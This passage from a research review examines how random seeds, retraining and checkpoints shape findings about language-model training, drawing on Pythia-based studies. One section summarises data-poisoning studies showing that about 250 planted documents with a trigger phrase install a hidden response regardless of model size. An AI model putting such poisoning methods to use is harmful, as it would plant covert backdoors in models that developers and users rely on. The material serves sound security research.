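Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected if they answered independently. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. If every question has four options and both models choose each option equally often, pₑ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer on 62.5% of questions.

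The agreement between each new run and the original run of the same size peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak probably just means that all the models start out with the same wrong default answer. By the end of training, two runs with similar scores disagree on more than a third of four-option questions. We can therefore learn something about models of a given size from one model's overall score, but its answer to a particular question may be specific to that run.

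Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M parameters, clearly went wrong. Their loss spiked during training, and their accuracy ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. If EleutherAI had published one of these as its only 410M model, plots across the suite would have a dip at that size, and researchers would probably have looked for the cause in the architecture.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for early signs of such failures in the parameters. They computed 14 statistics for each checkpoint, such as the average size and spread of the parameters, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order. The two failing runs departed from this order long before their scores dropped, and later returned to an earlier state.

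The time a run spent in each state predicted the final accuracy of the 410M runs with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But there were only ten runs, and the high R² mostly reflects the difference between the two that failed and the other eight. At 160M, where no run failed, the R² was 0.03. The prediction also needs at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it comes too late to save much computation. States learned from the 31M, 70M or 160M runs also distinguished the failing 410M runs, but states learned from the 14M runs did not.

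### What two runs have in common

Test scores compare only the models' final choices. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the full probability distributions that PolyPythias models give for the next token. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities. The divergence is zero when the models make identical predictions.

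Until about step 16, all the models spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, and the divergence between seeds hardly changes. From step 16 to about step 256, the models learn how common each token is and become much more alike. They then move sharply apart until about step 2,000, as they start to use the context. The loss keeps falling in every run during this period, so the runs are getting better at predicting text in different ways. After step 2,000, the runs slowly become more alike again, and this happens faster in larger models. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they started.

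The runs differ most on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, finished models differ more than untrained ones. Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds, including seed 3, which failed at 410M. That run should make the 410M models look less alike, so it can't explain why larger models are more alike.

A different kind of experiment gives some idea of which source of chance has the larger effect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned a 160M "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. Students sometimes pick up the preference, although the text never mentions animals. They counted how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

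| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Two models that start from the same parameters still have something in common after training on 300B tokens in different orders. Sharing starting parameters matters more here than training on the same text in the same order, but the evidence on text order is weaker because it comes from only two added models.

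Tang and colleagues had to add those two models themselves. The PolyPythias release lists three 160M runs as differing from the original only in their starting parameters, but Tang and colleagues report that those runs vary neither the starting parameters nor the text order. They also found that rerunning a seed did not closely reproduce the original model. The three checkpoints are a poor choice for separating the effects of starting parameters from those of text order.

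### Larger models

PolyPythias stops at 410M parameters because larger models require more computation, and there is much less evidence above that size. *PolyPythias* mentions one set of ten 7B models, each trained on 210B tokens, but their checkpoints are not public. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a 1.3B model on 100B tokens each. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the text order was fixed and only the starting parameters changed. Perplexity and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, were relatively stable.

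A 3B model gave steadier results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tests whether a short period of training on artificial languages helps a model later. Most of its experiments use single runs because of cost, but the most important configuration was run three times. Without the extra training, the three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on the benchmark tasks. The score on BLiMP, a grammar test, varied by 1.6 points. The apparent effect of the extra training on BLiMP ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a single run could have suggested that it helped or that it hurt.

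Average scores over many tests vary less between seeds than scores on individual tests, because the random differences partly cancel out. Single runs are therefore fairly safe for comparing sizes on average scores, but much less safe for deciding at what size a particular skill appears.

### The dispute over emergence

That second use matters for the debate over emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In their plots, performance stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13B parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did not improve until 68B. For several model families, MMLU scores stayed at the level of guessing up to about 10B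 parameters and were well above it at 70B to 280B.

Each point in these plots is a separate model. Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability always needs a particular model size, and noted that better training data might bring it out in smaller models. They also warned that scoring only exact answers can hide gradual progress. They found that loss on the correct answers for six of the tasks was already improving at sizes where accuracy was still flat.

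Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the tokens are roughly independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability of about p^L. Suppose p is 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.97 at four model sizes. The chance of getting a five-token answer entirely right is then 0.03, 0.17, 0.59 and 0.86. Accuracy per token improves gradually, but the exact-match score seems to jump between the second and third sizes.

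Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rescoring GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of checking whether the whole answer was right, the sharp rise became smooth. With a larger test set, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers. A short test can't show this, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

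Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probability it gave to each option, the jumps in performance disappeared.

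This is a strong argument against interpreting a jump in accuracy as a sudden change in the model. But it assumes that the chance of getting a token right rises smoothly with model size. With only one model per size, nobody can check whether models of the same size get similar results.

### A gradually rising chance of success

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that for some skills, runs with different random seeds had bimodal results, falling into one cluster that had learned the skill and another that hadn't. As models grow, the share of runs that learn the skill rises gradually. A researcher with only one run per size sees a jump when the run at one size fails and the run at the next succeeds.

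Their clearest evidence comes from adding long numbers. They trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits, with answers written backwards and hints marking each digit's position, and then tested them on 40 digits. They changed the size of the models by varying either the number of attention heads per layer in a six-layer network or the number of layers in a network with eight heads per layer, and trained 200 models with different seeds at each size.

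At the smallest sizes, no run could handle the longer sums. Successful runs first appeared at two heads per layer, or at three layers, and from those sizes up the results fell into two clusters. The most common result switched from failure to success at a particular size. Average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% rose much more gradually, except for a jump between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size with successful runs the minimum capacity for the skill. Training only one model per size will often miss it, because most runs at that size may still fail.

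To find out whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters, they used a continuous measure. They took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, since one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, and averaged it over the test. The two clusters were still there, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation can't account for this case.

The experiment on real language models used Qwen2.5 at 0.5B and 1.5B parameters. Training hundreds of such models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took the finished models and reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training all the parameters on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 restarts for each mixture, although the appendix gives 20 for the comparison of mixtures at 1.5B.

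When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most of the 0.5B models scored close to 0%. At 10% MMLU questions, the models fell into two clusters, one near 0% and one scoring 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or better. The 1.5B models all reached this level with 10% MMLU questions and split into two clusters at lower proportions.

The clusters also appeared in the loss. For the 0.5B models with 10% MMLU questions, Zhao and colleagues rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001) using a dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with one peak. The loss on the training text, however, had one smooth peak across the same 80 seeds. Ordinary prediction error can therefore look much the same in every run while a particular skill is present in only some of them.

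The Qwen result is less general than it sounds. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%, and the two clusters differed mainly in whether a model gave a valid multiple-choice answer at all. The 80 restarts also share nearly all their original parameters, so they are less independent than 80 full training runs would be. The 1.5B models went through their text five times and the 0.5B models only twice, so differences between the two sizes could also come from the amount of training.

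A third experiment shows that larger models do not always give more consistent results across training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule follows the grammar of the sentence and is right for English, and the other moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. In one version of the task, models with three layers all scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different answers, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they always applied the wrong rule.

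Inverse scaling can also occur when larger models are less likely to train successfully. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy fell and then rose as four-layer models got wider. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded at the middle widths, even though accuracy among successful runs kept improving with width. In a suite with one run per size, a drop between two sizes might likewise occur because the larger model's run happened to fail. Luck is a less likely explanation for the declines that Michaelov and Bergen found in Pythia, which extend over several sizes and many checkpoints.

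### What one run per size would show

Suppose a team trains one model at each of four increasing sizes, and the chance that a run learns some skill is 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95 at those sizes. The four outcomes are independent even if every run uses the same seed, because a seed produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes. The probability that the skill seems to appear at the second size and remain at the larger ones is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.24. The table gives the other possibilities.

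| What the team sees | Probability |
|---|---|
| Failure at the first size, success from the second | 0.24 |
| Failure at the first two sizes, success from the third | 0.36 |
| Failure at the first three sizes, success at the fourth | 0.15 |
| Success at every size | 0.03 |
| Failure at every size | 0.01 |
| A larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded | 0.21 |

Three times out of four, the team finds a clean threshold that doesn't exist. Two teams working independently would report the same threshold only about one time in five. Part of the gap between the arithmetic thresholds of GPT-3 (13B) and LaMDA (68B) could be this kind of chance variation, although the two families also differ in many other ways.

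Ten runs per size, as in PolyPythias, would show that the chance of success rises with model size but would measure it only roughly. If four runs out of ten succeed, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. At the smallest size in the example, all ten runs would fail about 35% of the time, and a team would wrongly conclude that models of that size can't learn the skill. With 80 runs, the chance that all of them fail would be about 0.02%.

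### Skills that arrive at random steps

Chance may affect when a model learns a skill, as well as whether it learns it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using all ten runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. The four skills were copying a string of tokens, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and identifying an indirect object. They counted a model as having learned a skill at the first checkpoint where the right token was its most likely prediction for a single test prompt.

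Runs of the same size learned the copying task at very different steps, though larger models learned it earlier on average. By the end of training, all ten runs at 160M and all ten at 410M could do the task, while some of the smaller models never learned it. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is continuous, so the scoring rule can't have caused the jump. But most checkpoints are 2B tokens apart, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks.

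Baherwani and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the models. At the first checkpoint with the skill, they recorded each head's attention weights, which set how much it draws from each earlier token. They copied these weights into the previous checkpoint one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. Copying the weights of the top 16 heads together produced most of the jump in the earlier model, with no other change to it.

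So by that point, the earlier model could already process the information and mainly lacked the ability to find it. This is good causal evidence, but it may overstate the role of attention. The researchers chose the 16 heads on the same prompt they used to measure the effect, which favours heads that happen to help on that prompt. Also, in a copying task, directing attention to the right token supplies much of the answer.

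Testing each skill on a single prompt is also a weakness, because it doesn't show when a model learns the whole skill. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model may learn different prompts of the same task at different steps. All ten runs at 410M succeeded on the original copying prompt, but only seven could do all the copying prompts they compared. In those seven runs, the sets of 16 heads for different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random, so the prompts share some of the same heads.

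Two artificial tasks suggest why a network might take a long and unpredictable time to find the right attention pattern. In one, the model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each new bit records whether the number of ones among three particular earlier bits is odd or even, and the model has to discover which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model found the right bits for one more output. Models with different seeds found them in different orders and at different times.

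The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the earlier bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, and models had made no progress on these patterns after 10,000 steps, though they could still learn patterns of one bit or of all 32. Difficulty in this task seems to depend more on the number of possible patterns than on their sparsity, which the paper's title refers to.

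In the other task, each cell in a row changes according to its neighbours, so the model only has to attend to three adjacent cells in the previous row. The flat period grew with the length of the row, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. The obstacle was finding the right cells, because when Baherwani and colleagues pushed the attention weights toward them, the flat period shrank to about 100 steps whatever the length of the row.

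Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it soon. This could explain why larger Pythia models learn earlier, since they generally have more heads. The 1B model is an exception, with only a third as many heads as the 410M model. If the number of heads matters most, the 1B model should learn such skills later than the 410M model, but one run at that size is not enough to tell.

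Baherwani and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to models above 1B parameters or to more sophisticated skills. Their artificial tasks also require attention to fixed positions, while the positions an induction head must attend to vary from text to text.

### One run against ten

Tigges and colleagues concluded that models of different sizes acquire skills after a similar number of tokens, while Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn earlier. These results seem to conflict, but the studies mostly cover different sizes. In Tigges and colleagues' models, which had 70M to 12B parameters, increasing size stopped speeding up learning at 70M for the pronoun task, 160M for completing dates and 410M for indirect objects. Baherwani and colleagues studied models with 14M to 410M parameters, mostly the range where increasing size still speeds up learning.

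Where the ranges overlap, the studies agree reasonably well. On the indirect-object task, Tigges and colleagues' 70M and 160M models lagged behind the 410M one. The two results can both be true if the gain in speed levels off somewhere around 100M to 400M parameters, depending on the skill.

"Similar" can also cover quite large differences, such as the fourfold range of token counts over which the name-mover heads appeared. Tigges and colleagues averaged their scores over many sentences, which hides the jumps on individual prompts.

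The timing of some skills probably varies much less between seeds than that of others. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that when induction heads form depends on the batch size and the length of the training passages, and that model size made no significant difference between 50M and 7B parameters. They repeated six of their training setups with three seeds each, and the timing hardly changed. Repeated pairs of tokens are common in ordinary text, so every run trains on many examples of copying them. Timing probably varies more for skills that the text exercises less often or that need several heads to work together.

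Random variation between runs could also explain why the 6.9B and 12B models were slow to learn the indirect-object task. If the six Pythia sizes from 410M upward all learned it equally fast on average and differed only by chance, the two largest would be the two slowest about 7% of the time (1 in 15). That is not rare enough to rule out chance, especially since Tigges and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. On the pronoun and date tasks, the same two models learned at about the same rate as the others. Repeated runs at 6.9B or 12B would settle the question, but PolyPythias has none above 410M.

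## Retraining experiments that change one factor at a time

Runs with different seeds show how much of a result comes from chance. To find out what causes a result, researchers repeat part of the training with one change and compare the new model with the original. They can do this only with open data and code, because the new run must otherwise match the original.

### What a restart needs

To restart a training run, a researcher needs more than a copy of the parameters. The optimizer keeps running averages of the changes it calculated from past batches, and restarting without them disrupts training at first. The researcher also needs the training code and the exact text that came next. Pythia's release includes all of these. Biderman and colleagues argue that comparing two models trained on different corpora would be a much weaker test than retraining a model with one change, because the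 corpora differ in many ways at once and even the order of the text may affect how biased a model becomes.

Restarting a run does not exactly reproduce the original. Tang and colleagues reran a Pythia seed and did not closely reproduce the original model, so a small gap between a restarted model and the original could come from differences in hardware or software. Ideally, a researcher would also restart the run with nothing changed, as a control.

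Restarting also takes much less compute than training from scratch. Pythia 6.9B took 33,500 GPU-hours to train, so repeating the last 7% takes about 2,300. The five restarts in the pronoun experiment described next total about 4,600 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of what training the same models from the beginning would take.

### Replacing masculine pronouns

Language models pick up social stereotypes from their training text. Biderman and colleagues tested how much this depends on how often masculine and feminine pronouns occur. They took four Pythia models trained on deduplicated text (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters) and retrained each from the checkpoint 21B tokens before the end, using the same text with the masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This covers the last 7% of training, or about 10,000 steps. For the 1.4B model, they also retrained the last 21%.

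The experiments used two tests of gender bias. In WinoBias, the model is given a sentence about two people with different jobs, such as a mover asking a librarian where the books are, and must choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". The score is the share of questions on which the model chooses the stereotyped pronoun, so 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the share of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence has the lower perplexity.

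The WinoBias score fell at every size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most of all in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models' accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, hardly changed, so the new text had not damaged them in general.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly because they are better at learning correlations in their training text. If so, an experiment on the 70M model alone would underestimate the effect of the same change on a large model. However, the trend is based on four sizes with one run each, and small models vary a good deal between runs.

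The researchers also had doubts about CrowS-Pairs. Its scores fluctuated noisily during training, and they could not tell whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable. They used a revised version because other researchers had criticised the original. They also had to adapt both CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, which were designed for other kinds of language system.

WinoBias has a further weakness here, because the researchers used only the questions whose expected answer is the stereotyped pronoun. If half the expected answers are "him" and half are "her", a model that became more likely to choose "her" on every question would lose points on the first half and gain them on the second. Its score would move towards 0.5 even if it still associated librarians with women and movers with men. A score below 0.5 is harder to explain this way, so the 6.9B result is better evidence that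 the model's associations changed.

The scores shifted even though the learning rate was very low and the updates were small. Pythia's learning rate declines to 10% of its peak, and by my calculation from the published schedule it is already down to about 11% when the last 7% of training begins.

### Whether the change has to come last

The feminine pronouns came at the very end of pretraining, so it remains unclear whether the same text would have had as much effect earlier. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used a different kind of text to test whether timing matters. They made six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from about 49B tokens into training, then trained each copy on another 500M tokens from a single source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or safety text that described harmful requests and criticised unsafe answers to them. All six then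 received the same post-training.

After training on example answers, the six models scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. All of them refused less often after the next stage, which trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the model trained on web text and by 24.0 for the one trained on safety text, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three seeds. The other four sources gave little or no protection. When Lu and colleagues trained models on safety text and web text in both orders, the protection appeared only if the safety text came last.

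The models looked the same until they were trained further, so testing the released checkpoints would have missed the difference. The effect also appeared in Pythia 1B. It nearly vanished when the same 500M tokens came after about 4T tokens of pretraining instead of 49B. Both models have about 1B parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of size.

### Checkpoints compared with finished runs

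Experiments like these start from a checkpoint. Researchers also use checkpoints as stand-ins for smaller training runs, which is riskier. Qi and colleagues showed this by comparing checkpoints from a 160B-token run with complete shorter runs. For both lengths, the table shows the percentage of problems in two mathematics sets that each model solved at least once in sixteen tries after fine-tuning.

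| Model and problem set | 20B tokens | 40B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete run, easiest problems | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| Checkpoint, easiest problems | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Complete run, second-easiest problems | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| Checkpoint, second-easiest problems | 12.6 | 8.7 |

The complete runs did equally well with 20B and 40B tokens, while the checkpoints got worse. Someone who looked only at the long run's checkpoints would conclude that the model lost some mathematical ability between those points. On ordinary multiple-choice tests before fine-tuning, the checkpoints and the complete runs both gained about 3 points over the same period, so those tests did not detect the checkpoints' decline.

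The likely cause is the learning rate. While it is high, each batch moves the parameters a long way, partly in directions that help only with that batch, so the parameters keep jumping around a good solution. Lowering the rate lets them settle into it. On the usual cosine schedule, the rate would still be about 96% of its peak after 20B of 160B tokens, and 85% after 40B. A run planned for 40B tokens would have finished lowering it by then. Qi and colleagues also mention repetition of the training data as a possible factor, and their comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the learning rate.

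Experiments with other schedules support this explanation. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) compared 405M-parameter models trained on 300B tokens. Those that kept a constant learning rate for most of the run and lowered it only at the end reached about the same final loss as a model on a cosine schedule. Developers could start lowering the rate at any point in the constant phase and quickly improve the loss.

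The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way around the problem that uses this property. The developers wanted to compare checkpoints at several points in a long run whose total length might change, and a cosine schedule would have left each checkpoint with a partly lowered rate. They therefore kept the rate constant in the main run and lowered it in a separate final phase to produce a finished model. In a trial at 100,000 steps, lowering the rate over 20,000 steps was enough to give a lower final loss than the cosine schedule. A model suite built this way could offer a finished model at several amounts of training, with some extra computation for each.

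Pythia has no such finished versions, so its checkpoints show only how one run developed. If the checkpoint at 30B tokens fails a task, a complete 30B-token run might still succeed. The gap between checkpoints and complete runs is small for loss and multiple-choice accuracy, so it probably has little effect on findings about the phases of word prediction. It is a much bigger problem for claims about how much training a model needs before it can solve problems after fine-tuning.

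### When induction heads form

Batch size and context length (the length of the training passages) can also change when something appears in training. Pythia keeps both constant across model sizes. Aoyama and colleagues varied them to see how they affect when induction heads form.

They trained GPT-2-style models with 50M, 125M and 350M parameters on 1B tokens each. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 passages and the passage length from 4 to 2,048 tokens, and added six Pythia models for comparison. They scored the heads with the attention half of Olsson and colleagues' random-token test. They fitted three connected straight lines to each model's score curve and took the first bend, where the score starts to rise, as the moment the heads begin to form.

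For six combinations of batch size and context length, each trained with three seeds, they obtained this formula:

U = e^13.54 × B^−0.47 × C^−0.589

Here U is the number of updates before the heads begin to form, B is the number of passages in a batch, and C is the number of tokens in a passage. With larger batches or longer passages, the heads begin to form after fewer updates. But the model reads B × C tokens at every update, so the number of tokens it has read by then is proportional to B^0.53 × C^0.411, which increases with both B and C.

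For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, so the exponent is 13.54 − 0.47 × 6.93 − 0.589 × 7.62, or about 5.79. This gives roughly 330 updates, or 0.7B tokens. The paper's main formula, fitted to 35 models including the six Pythias, has different constants (13.26, −0.37 and −0.62) and gives about 390 updates, or 0.8B tokens.

Tigges and colleagues reported that induction heads in most Pythia models emerge soon after 2B tokens, nearly three times as many tokens as the three-seed formula suggests. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise, while the heads are visible in Tigges and colleagues' curves only once their scores are clearly up. Pythia's checkpoints in this period are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so heads that begin to form at step 330 could still be weak at step 512 and strong at step 1,000, which is 2.1B tokens.

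With large batches, the heads may also form later than the formula gives. At a context length of 1,024, they began to form after about 970 updates with a batch of 128 passages and about 810 with a batch of 512, a drop of 16% rather than the formula's 48%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that, beyond some size, a larger batch no longer improves the quality of each update much. If Pythia's batch of 1,024 has no more effect than one of 512, and doubling the context length helps as little as it did with a batch of 16, the smallest they tested it with, the heads would begin to form after about 730 updates, or 1.5B tokens.

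| Estimate for Pythia | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from six setups with three seeds each | 330 | 0.7B |
| Formula from all 35 models | 390 | 0.8B |
| Assuming that batches above 512 make no difference | 730 | 1.5B |
| Heads visible, according to Tigges and colleagues | about 1,000 | about 2B |

The learning rate also differs. In the six setups, warm-up ended well before any induction heads appeared, but at step 330 Pythia's learning rate has reached only 23% of its peak. This could delay the heads, although nobody has tested it directly. The training text is a less likely cause. The Pile contains more repeated token pairs than the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, but in their experiments more repetition made the heads develop faster without changing when they started to form.

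The formula has no term for model size, because size made no significant difference. It does depend on batch size and context length, but the Pythia models share both, so they should all form induction heads at about the same point, as they appear to do. In OLMo 2, the 13B model's batch has four times as many tokens as the 1B model's. If the passages are equally long, the formula predicts that the 13B model will form induction heads in about half as many updates but after about twice as many tokens. A researcher who plotted both models against tokens would see the larger one form induction heads later and could easily attribute the delay to its size.

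The evidence that size doesn't matter is also limited. The 95% confidence interval for the size term runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a model 100 times as large could need anywhere from 45% fewer to 78% more updates. The only models in the fit above 350M parameters are Pythias, which have one run at each size and all use the same batch size and context length.

An earlier version of Pythia might have served as a test, because EleutherAI trained its 160M, 410M and 1.4B models with batches of 4M tokens, twice the current size. But the first checkpoints for those three models come after about 2.1B tokens, and the heads had probably started to form by then. A new experiment would be inexpensive, since training Pythia 160M on its first 10B tokens takes about 34 GPU-hours at the original speed. A small team could repeat that training with several batch sizes and save checkpoints every few steps.

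### Poisoned documents at four model sizes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses controlled training runs to study a security risk. An attacker who plants documents on the web may be able to teach a model a hidden response that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Under that assumption, an attacker would need far more documents to affect a large model than a small one, because larger models train on more text.

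The study trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of clean text, the study also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual number of tokens. With three seeds for every combination, there were 72 models in total. The hidden response to the trigger was only nonsense text, which is harmless in itself.

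The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600M model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13B model's. Models of different sizes also learned the response at similar stages of training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, and they matched most closely when the data contained 500. A small model was therefore a good guide to the number of poisoned documents, though not the percentage, that would affect a model more than 20 times its size.

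Souly and colleagues checked this on Pythia 6.9B with a different hidden response, in which the model switches to another language. Full runs at that size would have taken a lot of compute, so they restarted training from the halfway checkpoint and tried many mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The number of poisoned documents again mattered far more than their share of the text. This matches the results from models trained from scratch, which suggests that a restart can be a reasonable substitute for a full run in this kind of experiment.

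This seems to conflict with the safety-text experiment, in which a fixed amount of text lost its effect as the pretraining before it grew. A plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it. How often a model refuses requests probably depends on much more of its training. But even the hidden response slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text alone.

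They did not test whether the hidden response survives realistic post-training, and other work suggests that model size may matter more at that stage. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied models from 65M to 1.3B parameters. A fixed share of the tokens in their pretraining data came from planted text that favoured one answer over another. In the pretrained models, the effect was about the same at every size. After fine-tuning on example answers, the 65M model kept about 40% of it, while the 709M and 1.3B models kept less than 15%.

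## Tiny models trained on simplified text

The smallest models in the retraining experiments had 50M to 65M parameters, and models of that size write badly when trained on ordinary web text. Even at about 125M parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, a model can rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) considered two explanations. Writing coherent English might require hundreds of millions of parameters, or small networks might fail because web text covers too many subjects, so they have to store facts about all of them while learning how sentences work. To find out which, Eldan and Li trained tiny models on simplified text.

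### Writing and grading the stories

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about 2 million short stories for the project, using only words that a child of three or four would understand. Without further guidance, these models write much the same story over and over. Eldan told Quanta Magazine (*Tiny Language Models Come of Age*, 2023) that about a fifth of GPT-4's stories for four-year-olds were about children who go to the park and are scared of the slides. To get more variety, a program built prompts from a random verb, noun and adjective, drawn from a list of about 1,500 words, and random features such as a dialogue or a bad ending. One prompt asked for a story that uses the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and ends badly.

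Eldan and Li varied the width of their models from 64 to 1,024 and the depth from 1 to 12 layers. The models in most of their examples have 1M to 33M parameters, and each trains in at most 30 hours on a single GPU.

The answers in standard benchmarks are a word or a short phrase, so they are a poor test of whether a model can tell a story. Eldan and Li instead wrote about 50 story openings, most of which end mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 then graded the completions as if a student had written them, with scores out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The table gives the average grades for models with eight layers and for some larger models that Eldan and Li did not train.

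| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 (1M parameters) | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| Width 128 (2.5M) | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| Width 256 (8.3M) | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| Width 512 (28M) | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| Width 768 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| Width 1,024 | 8.25 | 8.92 | 7.13 |
| GPT-2 (125M) | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2 (774M) | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

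The narrowest model already gets passable grades for grammar, but its stories don't stay consistent with their openings. The consistency grade rises by 2.65 points when the width doubles from 64 to 128, which Eldan and Li describe as the point where consistency emerges. The loss also fell most over that step, from 2.08 to 1.65, so the ability did not appear suddenly while the loss improved smoothly. At a width of 768, the grades for grammar and consistency are close to GPT-4's, while the creativity grade is more than a point lower.

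The same order appears during training, when the grammar grade levels off before the other two. Eldan told Quanta Magazine that this happens because the loss rewards a model as much for predicting "I want to have" as for predicting "ice cream", whereas a child cares mainly about the ice cream.

### What width and depth buy

Eldan and Li also suggest that wider models know more facts and deeper ones keep better track of the story. The evidence for depth is fairly good. A one-layer model with a width of 1,024 and about 21M parameters gets almost the same grammar grade as the eight-layer model with 8.3M (7.77 against 7.72), but a lower consistency grade (7.47 against 8.02). Differences of this size may be partly noise, since both grades drop by about 0.4 between widths 768 and 1,024. But on a separate instruction-following test, the one-layer model gets 6.09 and the eight-layer model 7.92. Most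 of the benefit comes from the second layer, which raises the wide model's grade on that test to 8.04. This may be partly because an ordinary transformer needs two layers to form an induction head, though Eldan and Li did not test this.

The evidence that width helps with facts is weaker. It comes mainly from a few completions in which the one-layer model gets some facts right and the model of width 64 gets none, but the one-layer model also has about 20 times as many parameters. The 8.3M model is a quarter as wide as the one-layer model and does at least as well on the same prompts. For example, it predicts that a ball thrown into the air will "come down", while the one-layer model predicts "come true".

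### What a tiny model can and cannot complete

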